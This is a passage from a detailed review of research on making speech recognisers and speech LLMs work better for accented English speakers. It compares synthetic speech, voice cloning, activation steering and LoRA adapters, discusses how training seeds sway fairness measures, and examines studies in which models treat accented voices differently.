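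To test whether GPT-5.1's choices mattered, the researchers also replaced phonemes at random, at the same rates as GPT-5.1 (19% for Indian English and 35% for Korean). They then measured a small Whisper model's error rate on each kind of synthetic speech, and scored how closely the accent of the speech matched real recordings, with 1 as the closest match. The error rates below are Whisper's on the synthetic audio, not those of the recogniser after training.

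| Speech | Whisper's errors, Indian | Whisper's errors, Korean | Accent similarity, Indian | Accent similarity, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic voice | 6.4% | 7.3% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Adapted voice, no edits | 11.7% | 11.9% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1's edits | 14.8% | 33.8% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Random edits | 47.2% | 93.4% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Real recordings | 8.6% | 14.1% | 0.86 | 0.72 |

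Speech with random edits was barely intelligible, but it trained the recogniser nearly as well as GPT-5.1's edits did for Indian English, and only modestly worse for Korean. Even using the phonemes that human annotators had heard in real Indian recordings was usually less than a point better than using random ones.

The comparison with randomly edited speech shows that the choice of phonemes matters little in this system. Halychanskyi and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from exposure to varied pronunciation of any kind. However, the randomly edited speech also used the adapted voice, which produced most of the gain without any edits, so random variation may not have caused most of the improvement. Fine-tuning a recogniser on the unadapted American voice would help to settle this, but they do not report doing so.

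### How many recordings does the method need?

The researchers varied the number of reference recordings for the Indian speaker from one to 15. Going from one to three raised accent similarity from 0.67 to 0.74 and an automatic naturalness score from 1.85 to 2.46, and further recordings added little. GPT-5.1 needed no examples, presumably because it had already learned something about Indian pronunciation. These scores measure only the synthetic audio, so it is unclear whether using more than three recordings would help a recogniser trained on that audio.

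They also tried adding the 500 synthetic sentences to small numbers of real recordings. With three real Indian recordings, the synthetic speech lowered the error rate from 19.5% to 16.8%. With five Korean ones, it lowered the rate from 20.4% to 15.8%. The results also depended much less on which real recordings they chose. However, the synthetic sentences alone gave average error rates of 16.9% and 15.8%, so the few real recordings seem to have added almost nothing.

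For Indian English, about eight real recordings alone were enough to give better results than the mixture. Since the synthesiser used ten, a developer with ten Indian recordings might do just as well to train the recogniser on them directly. Synthetic speech was more useful for Korean English, where the mixture was better until there were about 25 real recordings.

### Voice, accent, vocabulary or recording conditions

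The synthetic training sentences came from the same list that the test speakers read. The speakers may also have recorded in similar conditions. Either could explain why training on one person's voice helped with other speakers.

An earlier experiment with real recordings makes both explanations less likely. In *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English with Transfer Learning*, Sullivan, Shibano and Abdul-Mageed (2022) fine-tuned a larger wav2vec 2.0 model on different parts of the ARCTIC collections. They always tested on sentences that were not in the training data. The table shows word error rates for L2-ARCTIC speakers.

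| First language | No fine-tuning | American readers | Five other accents | Three others with the accent | Same accent, including the test speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 23.3% | 28.8% | 18.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| Mandarin | 14.9% | 19.3% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Arabic | 11.0% | 14.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Spanish | 10.5% | 13.5% | 8.9% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Korean | 8.2% | 10.2% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
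| Hindi | 6.9% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Training on American readers made recognition worse for every group, so exposure to this kind of sentence was not enough to improve it. Exposure to the corpus was not enough either. When Sullivan and colleagues trained only on Hindi speakers, errors rose for all five other groups in L2-ARCTIC, including from 8.2% to 10.7% for Korean speakers.

Training on three other people with the same accent gave roughly 60% to 80% of the improvement gained from a training set that included the test speaker. That set was also larger, so the individual's voice may account for less than the remaining 20% to 40%. This is good evidence that a recogniser can learn an accent and not just one person's voice, though it may learn accents less reliably from synthetic speech.

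Training on accented speech also narrowed the gap with American speakers. With a separate model for each accent, the average error rate fell from 12.5% to 7.4% for L2-ARCTIC speakers and from 2.2% to 1.7% for American readers. The gap shrank from 10.2 to 5.7 points, and the ratio between the two rates fell from 5.6 to 4.4. But because Hindi training harmed other groups, a system with several such models must choose the right one for each user.

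Vocabulary can matter more when a speaker's subject is new to the recogniser. At Apple, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Text Is All You Need*, adapted a recogniser trained on audiobooks to individual speakers, using one minute of real speech and a large amount of synthetic speech. They varied the synthetic voice and the text separately:

| Training material | LJSpeech (one reader) | TED speakers |
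|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 7.7% | 11.3% |
| One minute of real speech | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| Plus synthetic speech, same voice, relevant text | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| Plus synthetic speech, another voice, relevant text | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Plus synthetic speech, same voice, audiobook text | 6.0% | 10.9% |

Synthetic speech in another person's voice worked almost as well as synthetic speech in the speaker's own, but switching to audiobook text removed most of the benefit. However, the synthesiser was trained only on audiobooks and may have reproduced unusual accents poorly. The ARCTIC sentences come mostly from old fiction, much like the audiobooks used to train Sullivan and colleagues' recogniser, which may be why text alone did not help in their study.

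### Personal adapters for Whisper

If adaptation learns something specific to one person, a model trained on that person's speech should beat one trained on many people. Katkov and Liotta (2026) tested this in *Understanding Personalization Gains in Whisper ASR*, using LoRA adapters for four sizes of Whisper. They trained a personal adapter on 13 to 17 minutes of speech from each speaker, and a pooled adapter on the same recordings from all the selected speakers. The table shows word error rates for Whisper small.

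| Collection | No adapter | Pooled adapter | Personal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 9.4% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 11.1% | 8.7% | 10.4% |

The pooled adapter was clearly better on the parliamentary speeches, where speakers share a formal style and use similar vocabulary, and the transcripts follow shared conventions. Neither adapter made much difference on audiobooks. Katkov and Liotta conclude that an improvement over unadapted Whisper is not enough to show that a model has learned an individual's speech.

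However, the pooled adapter had an advantage because it was trained on far more audio, including the test speaker's own recordings. Comparing each speaker's adapter with one trained on the same amount of another person's speech would better test what is specific to the speaker. Katkov and Liotta also did not separate speakers by accent or measure noise and echo, so the effect of accent cannot be separated from that of recording conditions.

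Adaptation helped most where Whisper made the most errors. For the hardest tenth of Common Voice speakers, personal adapters lowered error rates by 5.1 to 11.4 points, depending on the size of Whisper, and pooled adapters lowered them by 6.7 to 12.6. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked the hardest speakers by their errors on the test recordings. Some of those speakers would have had unusually bad results by chance, and those results would tend to improve after any change to the model.

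Adaptation did not always reduce the ratio between the error rates of hard and easy speakers. In a separate test of pooled adapters on Whisper medium, the error rate fell from 19.7% to 17.5% for the hardest tenth of speakers and from 2.6% to 2.3% for the easiest fifth. The gap narrowed by almost two percentage points, but the ratio rose slightly, from 7.5 to 7.7.

### Would a speech LLM gain as much?

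None of these experiments adapted a speech LLM. Before training, Halychanskyi and colleagues' recogniser got about a quarter of the words wrong. In Roll and colleagues' tests on L2-ARCTIC, Phi-4 got only about 4% wrong for Hindi and Korean speakers, even without examples in its prompt. Phi-4 therefore has much less room to improve, and it may already handle many of the pronunciations that wav2vec 2.0 learned from synthetic speech.

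Sullivan and colleagues' results suggest that a language model would reduce the benefit of accent training but not remove it. They added a simple language model that predicts each word from the previous three. Training on Korean speakers lowered the error rate on their speech by 3.2 points without the language model and by 2.0 points with it, from 4.8% to 2.8%. For Vietnamese speakers, the benefit fell from 11.2 points to 9.7 when the language model was added. An LLM uses far more context, so it could reduce the benefit further.

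### When one synthetic voice represents a group

Halychanskyi and colleagues warn that simplified synthetic speech may not capture the variety within an accent group. Their "Indian English" speakers all have Hindi as their first language, so the results may not apply to people whose first language is Tamil or Bengali. Copying several people would add variety. If three recordings per person are enough, ten could cover three speakers, but the researchers did not test this.

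GPT-5.1 may also have exaggerated the Korean accent. Its edits nearly tripled Whisper's errors on the synthetic speech without making the accent more similar to real recordings. Whisper's error rate was 21.6% when the synthesiser used the phonemes and rhythm of real Korean speakers, compared with 33.8% when it used GPT-5.1's edits.

Commercial voice cloning can exaggerate or neutralise a speaker's accent. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, played 26 people clones of their own voices. Six said that ElevenLabs' clone overemphasised their accent, and eight said that Speechify's neutralised it. One participant felt that the only Indian voice on a voice assistant sometimes sounded like mockery. If a developer uses cloned speech only to train a recogniser, nobody has to listen to it, but the recogniser could still learn the distorted accent.

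Cloned speech with a weakened accent would be a problem for training, because it would lack pronunciations that the recogniser needs to learn. Researchers call a mismatch between a synthesiser's accent and the original speaker's "accent hallucination", according to *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026). In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that listeners rated clones of heavily accented Mandarin speakers as less like the originals than clones of standard speakers. Cloning also improved intelligibility more for accented speech than for standard speech, which may mean that the clones had lost part of the accent.

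Copying a speaker's voice with a synthesiser also puts that speaker at risk. *Not My Voice!* (2024) lists impersonation, identity theft and data collection without consent among the harms of speech generators. Anyone who obtained the adapted synthesiser could use it to imitate the speaker, so developers should ask for explicit consent to copy a voice, even if they plan to use the copy only to train a recogniser.

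## Small trained adapters and steering of the audio encoder

Fine-tuning on real or synthetic speech usually changes a recogniser's own weights. LoRA adapters and steering leave those weights unchanged. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (March 2026), Sun, Xiao and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM from Alibaba. On Scottish speech, steering lowered the word error rate from 26.72% to 6.80%, and adapters lowered it to 9.25%. But the test's design exaggerates these gains, and similar steering vectors gave almost no benefit in later tests.

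### How steering works

Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder has 32 layers. At one of them, the researchers averaged the activations over recordings of standard English, then over recordings in the accent. The steering vector **v** is the difference between the two averages. When the model transcribes a new recording, the system scales this vector and adds it to the activations at that layer:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{standard}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{accented}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \alpha \, \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

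Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation vector at time step *t*, and α sets the strength of the shift.

Real activation vectors contain over a thousand numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose activations average (5, 6) for standard recordings and (2, 2) for Scottish ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the scaled direction (0.6, 0.8). With a strength of 2, the system adds (1.2, 1.6) at every time step, so a Scottish activation at (1, 3) moves to (2.2, 4.6). With a strength of 5, the same activation moves to (4, 7).

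Sun and colleagues used pairs of recordings in which a standard and an accented speaker read the same sentence, so differences in wording should cancel out. They computed each steering vector from 80% of the speakers and tested it on the remaining speakers, who read different sentences. Someone has to specify which accent to correct for. The method also applies the same shift at every moment, although an accent usually changes only some sounds.

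### Steering and adapters on eight accents

The five native accents come from VCTK, a collection of British and other English speech, and the three non-native ones from L2-ARCTIC. The table shows word error rates.

| Accent | Pairs for training adapters | Before | Steering | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 197 | 26.72% | 6.80% | 9.25% |
| South African | 44 | 29.86% | 4.35% | 27.10% |
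| Canadian | 51 | 37.27% | 3.47% | 32.60% |
| Northern Irish | 49 | 36.27% | 6.64% | 31.57% |
| Irish | 87 | 31.91% | 6.41% | 30.28% |
| Arabic | 802 | 18.13% | 10.07% | 7.20% |
| Hindi | 790 | 14.26% | 10.22% | 7.82% |
| Spanish | 796 | 15.31% | 9.39% | 8.61% |

Steering outperformed adapters where there were fewer than 200 training pairs, but adapters did better where there were about 800. Sun and colleagues conclude that steering suits accents with little data. However, they sampled 1,000 pairs per accent to compute the steering vectors, so the two methods may have used different amounts of speech.

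Steering at layers 15 to 19 gave the most reliable improvements. Steering before layer 15 made little difference, and steering at the last layer greatly increased errors. The researchers suggest that steering at late layers gives the model too little opportunity to adjust to the shift. The best layer also depended on the steering strength. Native accents gained more from late layers at a strength of 2 and from middle layers at 5.

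The error rates in the table are much higher than a user would normally see. For each accent, the researchers chose 100 recordings that the unadapted model had transcribed perfectly and 100 in which it had made errors. If the recordings are about equally long, the overall rate of 26.72% for Scottish means that the model got about 53% of the words wrong in the recordings with errors. If only one in five ordinary Scottish recordings contained an error, the overall rate would be about 11%, and the possible gain in percentage points would shrink in proportion.

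The researchers also appear to have chosen the layer and strength on the test data. They tried 32 layers and four strengths, or 128 combinations, on the same 200 recordings they used for the comparison with adapters, and mention no separate validation set. They don't say how they chose the settings for the table, but its gains are close to the best in the search. The best of 128 combinations will usually look better on the recordings used to choose it than on new ones.

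Some of the errors on Canadian speech may have had little to do with accent. Canadian speech had the highest error rate before steering, although it is close to standard American English, and steering removed nine-tenths of the errors. For example, Qwen2-Audio can also answer questions about a recording, so it may sometimes have written something other than a transcript. If so, almost any shift in the activations might have helped. Comparing the steering vectors with random vectors of the same length would test this, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

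### Later tests of steering vectors

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (September 2026), Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis computed similar vectors for three recognisers without a separate LLM. They searched many settings, then examined 22 of them more closely. None of the 22 lowered any group's error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. The largest reduction, which came from only 36 recordings, was for Spanish speakers in the Speech Accent Archive. Their error rate fell from 11.96% to 11.27%, compared with an error rate of 3.30% for English speakers.

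Steering could change the activations substantially without improving recognition. Bourrel and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell men's recordings from women's, then steered the activations for men's recordings towards those for women's, which were transcribed with fewer errors. The share of men's recordings that the classifier labelled as female rose from 8% to nearly 100%, but the word error rate also rose slightly. A steering vector can therefore capture a difference between groups that has little to do with recognition errors.

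A month later, Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026), in *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR*, computed steering vectors from unmatched sentences, because most speech collections lack matched pairs. They picked the best layer and strength after seeing the results, which should have inflated the gains, yet the average character error rate fell by no more than 0.07 points. They conclude that this kind of steering fails without matched sentences. But matching may not be enough, since Bourrel and colleagues found only small gains on the Speech Accent Archive, where every speaker reads the same paragraph. Neither team tested a speech LLM, which might respond differently.

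Herron and colleagues had much more success when they trained the vectors. They kept the recogniser frozen, started each vector at zero and adjusted it to reduce transcription errors. Each vector is a very small adapter, and training it requires transcribed speech. The table shows character error rates on the Sonos voice commands for vectors trained on different groups of speakers.

| Speakers used to train the vectors | Wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper small |
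|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.82% | 5.84% | 3.87% |
| The whole collection | 5.75% | 4.14% | 2.89% |
| The same dialect | 5.68% | 3.80% | 2.82% |
| The same K-means cluster, out of 100 | 5.39% | 3.50% | 2.65% |
| The test speaker only | 6.25% | 4.33% | 2.92% |

A single set of vectors shared by all speakers gave 73% to 85% of the largest improvement, so much of the gain probably comes from adapting to short voice commands and the way they are transcribed in the collection. Clusters helped more than dialect labels, but clusters based on accent embeddings were no better than those based on speakers' voices, so the additional benefit may not come from accent either.

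The spread of error rates between demographic groups also narrowed in almost every case. Herron and colleagues measured this spread by standard deviation, which can fall even when the ratio between groups' error rates rises, as can the gap in percentage points.

*SALSA* (May 2026), by Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues, reports that trained vectors can also work in speech LLMs. They tested Qwen2-Audio on children's speech but did not test accents. With 2,000 training recordings, the word error rate fell from 28.6% to 15.8% when children repeated set sentences, but rose from 30.5% to 38.7% in conversation. The vectors worked best in the later encoder layers, so the advantage of middle layers in Sun and colleagues' experiment may apply only to vectors computed from averages.

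### An adapter for each region

In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) of Stimuler, a language-learning company, trained separate LoRA adapters for English speakers from India, Indonesia and Latin America. The adapters attach to the language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Training each one on 9,000 recordings took about six hours on one graphics processor. The adapted model produces an exact transcript, which keeps fillers such as "um" for feedback on fluency, and a corrected one.

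The results below, from September 2026, are for the exact transcripts:

| Region | WER before | WER after | Names recognised before | Names recognised after | Fillers kept before | Fillers kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 11.02% | 5.95% | 65.3% | 79.5% | 5.3% | 76.8% |
| Indonesia | 13.20% | 7.36% | 70.8% | 84.6% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Latin America | 16.76% | 10.00% | 68.8% | 81.9% | 10.4% | 76.5% |

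The gap in word error rate between speakers from India and Latin America shrank from 5.7 to 4.1 points, but the ratio of the two error rates grew from 1.52 to 1.68. Husain and colleagues did not test standard-accent speakers, so it is unclear whether the gap between them and these two groups narrowed.

Better handling of accents probably explains only part of the improvement. The unadapted model left out most fillers, and each missing "um" counts as an error against a verbatim reference transcript. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the transcripts for both training and testing, so the adapters could lower the error rate by learning its transcription style. A person checked 250 transcripts per region and found high agreement, but the paper reports no separate error rates for them.

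The choice of training recordings also mattered. Husain and colleagues selected recordings whose existing transcripts seemed to contain names, for instance because they had capital letters mid-sentence. Adapters trained on these recordings recognised 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points more of the names than adapters trained on random recordings, but they kept fewer of Indian speakers' fillers (76.8% rather than 87.9%).

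Husain and colleagues did not compare the regional adapters with one adapter trained on all three regions, or test an adapter on speakers from another region. The experiment therefore shows that adapters can improve recognition, but not that each region needs its own.

### Averaging six accent adapters

In *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025) compared shared and separate adapters. They trained six adapters for Whisper small's encoder, one for each accent in L2-ARCTIC, and a shared adapter for the decoder. When a speaker's accent was unknown, the system averaged all six. They also tested the system on LibriSpeech recordings of native speakers reading audiobooks, to check whether training on accented speech made recognition of native speech worse. The table shows word error rates.

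| Method | L2-ARCTIC | LibriSpeech | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.77% | 5.78% | 8.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.21% | 7.90% | 4.3 |
| One adapter for all accents | 12.32% | 6.32% | 6.0 |
| Average of six accent adapters | 11.77% | 5.81% | 6.0 |

Full fine-tuning gave the smallest gap, but more than half of the narrowing came from worse recognition of native speakers. Averaging the accent adapters helped second-language speakers more and barely affected native speakers. The texts in the two collections differ, so the gap does not come only from accent.

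When the system knew the accent, the matching adapter alone did worse than an equal average of all six. The best mixture gave the matching adapter half the weight and divided the rest among the others. Bagat and colleagues conclude that the adapters contain knowledge that helps with other accents. But when they left an accent out of training, the mixture was no better than a single shared adapter.

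### Routing between nine accents

A more elaborate system can choose a new mixture for each recording. In *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction* (July 2025), Mu, Wei and colleagues combined Whisper large-v3's encoder with the language model Llama 3.2. The language model receives both the encoded audio and Whisper's draft transcript, and writes a corrected one. The researchers trained one adapter, or "expert", for each of nine English accents, froze the experts, and trained the system to combine them:

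1. **Global routing.** An accent recogniser assigns a probability to each accent, using the whole recording. It might give 60% to Indian, 25% to British and 15% to the other seven together.
2. **Local routing.** In each layer of the language model, a small network produces a second set of weights, which can change from one position in the sequence to the next.
3. **Thresholds.** Experts whose weight is below a threshold drop out of that set. The thresholds start at one-ninth, and training adjusts them separately for each layer. In the example, only the Indian and British experts would remain in the global set at first.
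4. **Combination.** The layer rescales the remaining weights, adds the two sets together and uses the totals to mix the experts' outputs.

Leaving out a constant term, the output of a layer is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{out}} = W_0\mathbf{h} + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{9} p_j B_j A_j \mathbf{h}$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix, $B_jA_j$ is the expert for accent *j*, and $p_j$ is its combined weight. Here α is a fixed scaling factor for LoRA, not the steering strength.

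A final step gives a larger language model five candidate transcripts, written as both words and phonemes, and asks it for the best version. The table shows word error rates for five of the nine accents, and its last three rows cover all nine.

| | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper, fully fine-tuned | One shared adapter | Mixture of experts | Mixture and final correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 2.02% | 1.43% | 1.38% | 0.80% | 0.54% |
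| American | 6.84% | 3.60% | 3.52% | 2.60% | 2.23% |
| Indian | 7.19% | 4.77% | 4.56% | 3.35% | 2.91% |
| Japanese | 14.99% | 3.40% | 3.38% | 3.34% | 2.71% |
| South African | 13.79% | 11.28% | 11.49% | 9.00% | 8.62% |
| Average | 6.34% | 3.29% | 3.20% | 2.49% | 2.07% |
| Gap in points | 13.0 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Max/min ratio | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 16.0 |

The full system lowered the average error rate by 67% compared with the original Whisper, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same accents achieved more than two-thirds of that reduction. The mixture improved on a single adapter, especially for South African speakers, whose error rate fell from 11.49% to 9.00%. The gap between South African and British speakers narrowed in percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates more than doubled, mostly because the British rate fell almost to zero while South African speakers still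 had about one word in twelve transcribed incorrectly.

The benefit depends on identifying the accent correctly. Without the accent recogniser, the average error rate was 3.08%. With a recogniser that was right 51% of the time, it rose to 3.15%, and with one that was right 91% of the time, it fell to 2.49%. Bakari and colleagues' classifier identified the accents of new speakers correctly only 66% of the time, so the benefit might be much smaller for speakers the system has not heard before. Mu and colleagues do not say whether their test speakers also appear in the training data.

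Training adapters for types of sound instead of accents avoids the need to identify a speaker's accent. Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, trained six adapters for a small CTC recogniser, one for vowels and five for types of consonant. They reasoned that different accents often alter the same kinds of sound. They left each L2-ARCTIC accent out of training in turn and tested on it. The average word error rate was 17.9% without adaptation, 11.4% with a single adapter and 10.0% with the six, which gave the best result for every accent.

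It is doubtful that each adapter specialised in its own sounds. The model that sorted the audio into types of sound classified only 36% of L2-ARCTIC frames correctly, although a trainable router could correct some of its mistakes. The six adapters also have several times as many weights as the single one, which may explain part of the improvement. Dahal and colleagues do not report testing a single adapter of the same total size.

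### Adapting to a speaker's proficiency

Second-language speakers with the same accent can differ greatly in fluency, and an adapter that helps one group of learners can harm another. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (Sun, Zhu and Shi, 2025) reports such a case with Whisper small, using recordings of learners graded from A2 (elementary) to C1 (advanced). An ordinary LoRA adapter lowered the average word error rate from 10.2% to 9.2%, but raised it from nearly 17% to about 20% for A2 learners, who contributed 2.7% of the words in the recordings.

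Most of the new errors were inserted words. In the development set, 224 of the 295 words inserted into A2 transcripts were "and". Sun, Zhu and Shi think the model learned to expect such words in hesitant speech. A test that counts how many recordings got better or worse also found a significant decline, so the problem was not confined to a handful of recordings, although a few transcripts that repeat "and" could account for much of the total.

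They tried two remedies. One was to train the encoder to predict the speaker's level as well as the transcript:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcript}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{level}}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right measures an error that training tries to reduce. The other remedy, masking, blanks out short stretches of time and bands of frequency in A2 recordings, which adds variety to the scarce training data without changing the learner's speaking pace. Predicting the level lowered the average error rate to 8.1%, masking lowered it to 7.4%, and both together lowered it to 7.2%.

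The combination lowered the error rate for A2 learners to roughly 14%, about six points below the rate with the ordinary adapter. This was also lower than their rate with unadapted Whisper, but the average error rate for all learners had fallen by a larger proportion. Much of the improvement for A2 learners therefore came from undoing the harm caused by the ordinary adapter.

Another approach builds fairness directly into the training objective. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, trained adapters on conversations in 26 accents of English. One of their methods, Group DRO, focuses on whichever accent group *g* currently has the largest training error:

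$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \max_g \mathcal{L}_g$$

Used alone on the largest Whisper model, it gave a higher average error rate than ordinary training and a wider gap between the best- and worst-served accents. They then combined it with ordinary training and two techniques meant to stop a model from relying on misleading patterns. The table shows the word error rate averaged over the accents, and the gap.

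| Whisper model | Average, ordinary | Average, combined | Gap, ordinary | Gap, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 26.7% | 24.1% | 30.1 points | 30.8 points |
| Medium | 31.8% | 28.2% | 47.6 points | 35.3 points |
| Small | 32.9% | 30.3% | 39.4 points | 45.1 points |
| Base | 38.7% | 33.7% | 47.9 points | 59.8 points |
| Tiny | 48.9% | 41.0% | 54.1 points | 57.8 points |

The combined objective lowered the average error for all five models but widened the gap between speaker groups for four of them.

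### Six identical training runs, six different gaps

Some of these changes in the gap may be due to chance, because training involves random choices, such as the order of the recordings. Swain, Mu, Husain and their colleagues do not report repeating their training with different seeds, the numbers that determine these choices.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy trained Granite-Speech-2B's projector and LoRA adapters six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, starting from the same released weights and changing only the random seed. Across the six runs, the word error rate varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, so the models would have looked practically identical if tested only on audiobooks.

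For Black speakers in Fair-Speech, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between training runs. The usual 95% confidence interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for randomness in training. Most of the variation remained when the researchers switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so the order of the training recordings is the most likely cause.

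The same experiment tested Ginjala and colleagues' earlier idea that audio compression explains differences in fairness between models. They varied the compression and kept the rest of the model and the training data the same. Their main measure was the gap between the best- and worst-served groups divided by the overall error rate. For ethnicity, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in this measure and compression for 8%. For accents, the figures were 91% and 1%, although that result was not statistically significant. Compression mattered more than the seed for age and gender, but its effects on the two went in opposite directions. The experiment gives little support to the idea that heavier compression widens accent gaps.

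The researchers also calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be before it exceeds what the seed alone would usually produce. If results from different seeds have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and 95% of such differences fall within

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

For the max/min ratio between ethnic groups, σ was 0.278, so two runs must differ by more than 0.77 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. For the ratio between accents, the threshold is 3.38. By this standard, chance could explain the 0.21 rise in the ratio between Black and Asian speakers when Kolluri and colleagues added adapters. It could also explain the extra 0.9 points of error for Black speakers after their first cut to the encoder.

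These thresholds are only a rough guide to other systems because they come from six runs of one model. With 960 hours of more varied audiobooks, the seed mattered less than compression on most measures. The accent ratio is especially unstable because it rises when a run does badly overall.

Random variation can change the ranking of training methods even in studies that don't compare groups. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) describes speech recognisers for Garhwali, a language of northern India. With one method, five random seeds gave word error rates from 46.3% to 47.9%, while the averages for the three methods differed by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. The best seed for one method was not the best for another, so comparing each method's best run could also identify the wrong method as best. Training every method with the same set of seeds makes the comparison fairer.

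The number of runs this requires depends on the measure. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio between ethnic groups would take five runs per method. For accents, even a difference of 1.0 would take about 24 runs, which few researchers could manage. Publishing each accent group's error rate from several runs would at least show whether a reported change is larger than the variation between runs.

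## Lower scores for accented speakers whose words are understood

Suppose two job applicants give the same answer in a recorded interview. A speech LLM transcribes both without an error, then gives one applicant 4 out of 5 and the other 3. The word error rate is zero for both, so no test of recognition would reveal the problem. This is unequal treatment: the model responds differently to the same words because of how they sound. It can be written as a difference between two average scores, with the words held constant:

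$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{words}, \text{accent } A] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{words}, \text{accent } B]$$

Recognition errors can also produce a score difference between accents, because a model may mark down an answer it misrecognises. To show unequal treatment, researchers therefore have to check that the model recognised the words equally well in both accents.

Some companies already use AI to transcribe and analyse interview responses, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). A speech LLM works from the audio, so an accent can influence its judgement directly as well as through transcription errors.

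Human interviewers also mark down accented speakers for reasons other than difficulty understanding them. *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) found that how easily interviewers understood the speaker had no significant effect on the bias. The stereotype that people with non-standard accents are less competent predicted the bias much better. The bias was also stronger against women than against men.

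### What cloned voices hold constant

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, tested whether speech LLMs also treat speakers differently. They used cloned voices to ask for everyday advice, and built the test in four steps:

1. **Choose the voices.** They took two speakers for each of six English accents from a collection of conversations, one with a male-sounding voice and one with a female-sounding voice.
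2. **Clone them.** A speech synthesiser copied each of the 12 voices from a sample of the speaker's recordings.
3. **Generate the questions.** Every cloned voice asked the same 40 questions, once fluently and once with hesitations. This produced 960 recordings.
4. **Collect the replies.** Three speech LLMs (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) answered every recording, which gave 2,880 replies.

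Voice cloning removes several differences that complicate comparisons between recordings of real people. The wording and the synthesiser are the same for every voice, and microphone quality does not vary. If replies to two cloned voices differ consistently, the cause must be something in the voices.

The accent may not be the cause, though, because each combination of accent and gender has only one voice. The scores for "Eastern European women" come from one woman's cloned voice, so her pitch, her speaking style or a flaw in the clone could be responsible. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects.

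The clones may also have lost part of their accents. The small Whisper model had almost the same error rate on all six, from 10.8% to 11.5%, whereas its error rates for real accents in Ginjala and colleagues' comparison differed by a factor of more than three. Similar error rates help this experiment by reducing the influence of recognition, but one would also expect them if the synthesiser had made the voices sound more alike.

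The speech LLMs could barely identify the accents. On 180 of the recordings, they were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and they answered "Mainstream US English" in 95% of cases. A model can still respond to an accent it cannot identify, but the result could also mean that many of the clones sounded fairly American.

### Less helpful replies to Eastern European voices

The table shows each model's word error rate by accent. The last column gives the results of a separate test in which 18 people read sets of four replies, without knowing which voices had prompted them, and chose the most and least helpful reply in each set.

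| Accent | LFM2-Audio WER | OmniVinci WER | Qwen3-Omni WER | Human preference for the replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 116.2% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 0.249 |
| Mainstream US | 33.2% | 8.0% | 6.2% | 0.202 |
| Latin American | 43.1% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.157 |
| Southern British | 15.1% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 0.152 |
| Chinese | 32.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0.126 |
| Eastern European | 57.4% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.114 |

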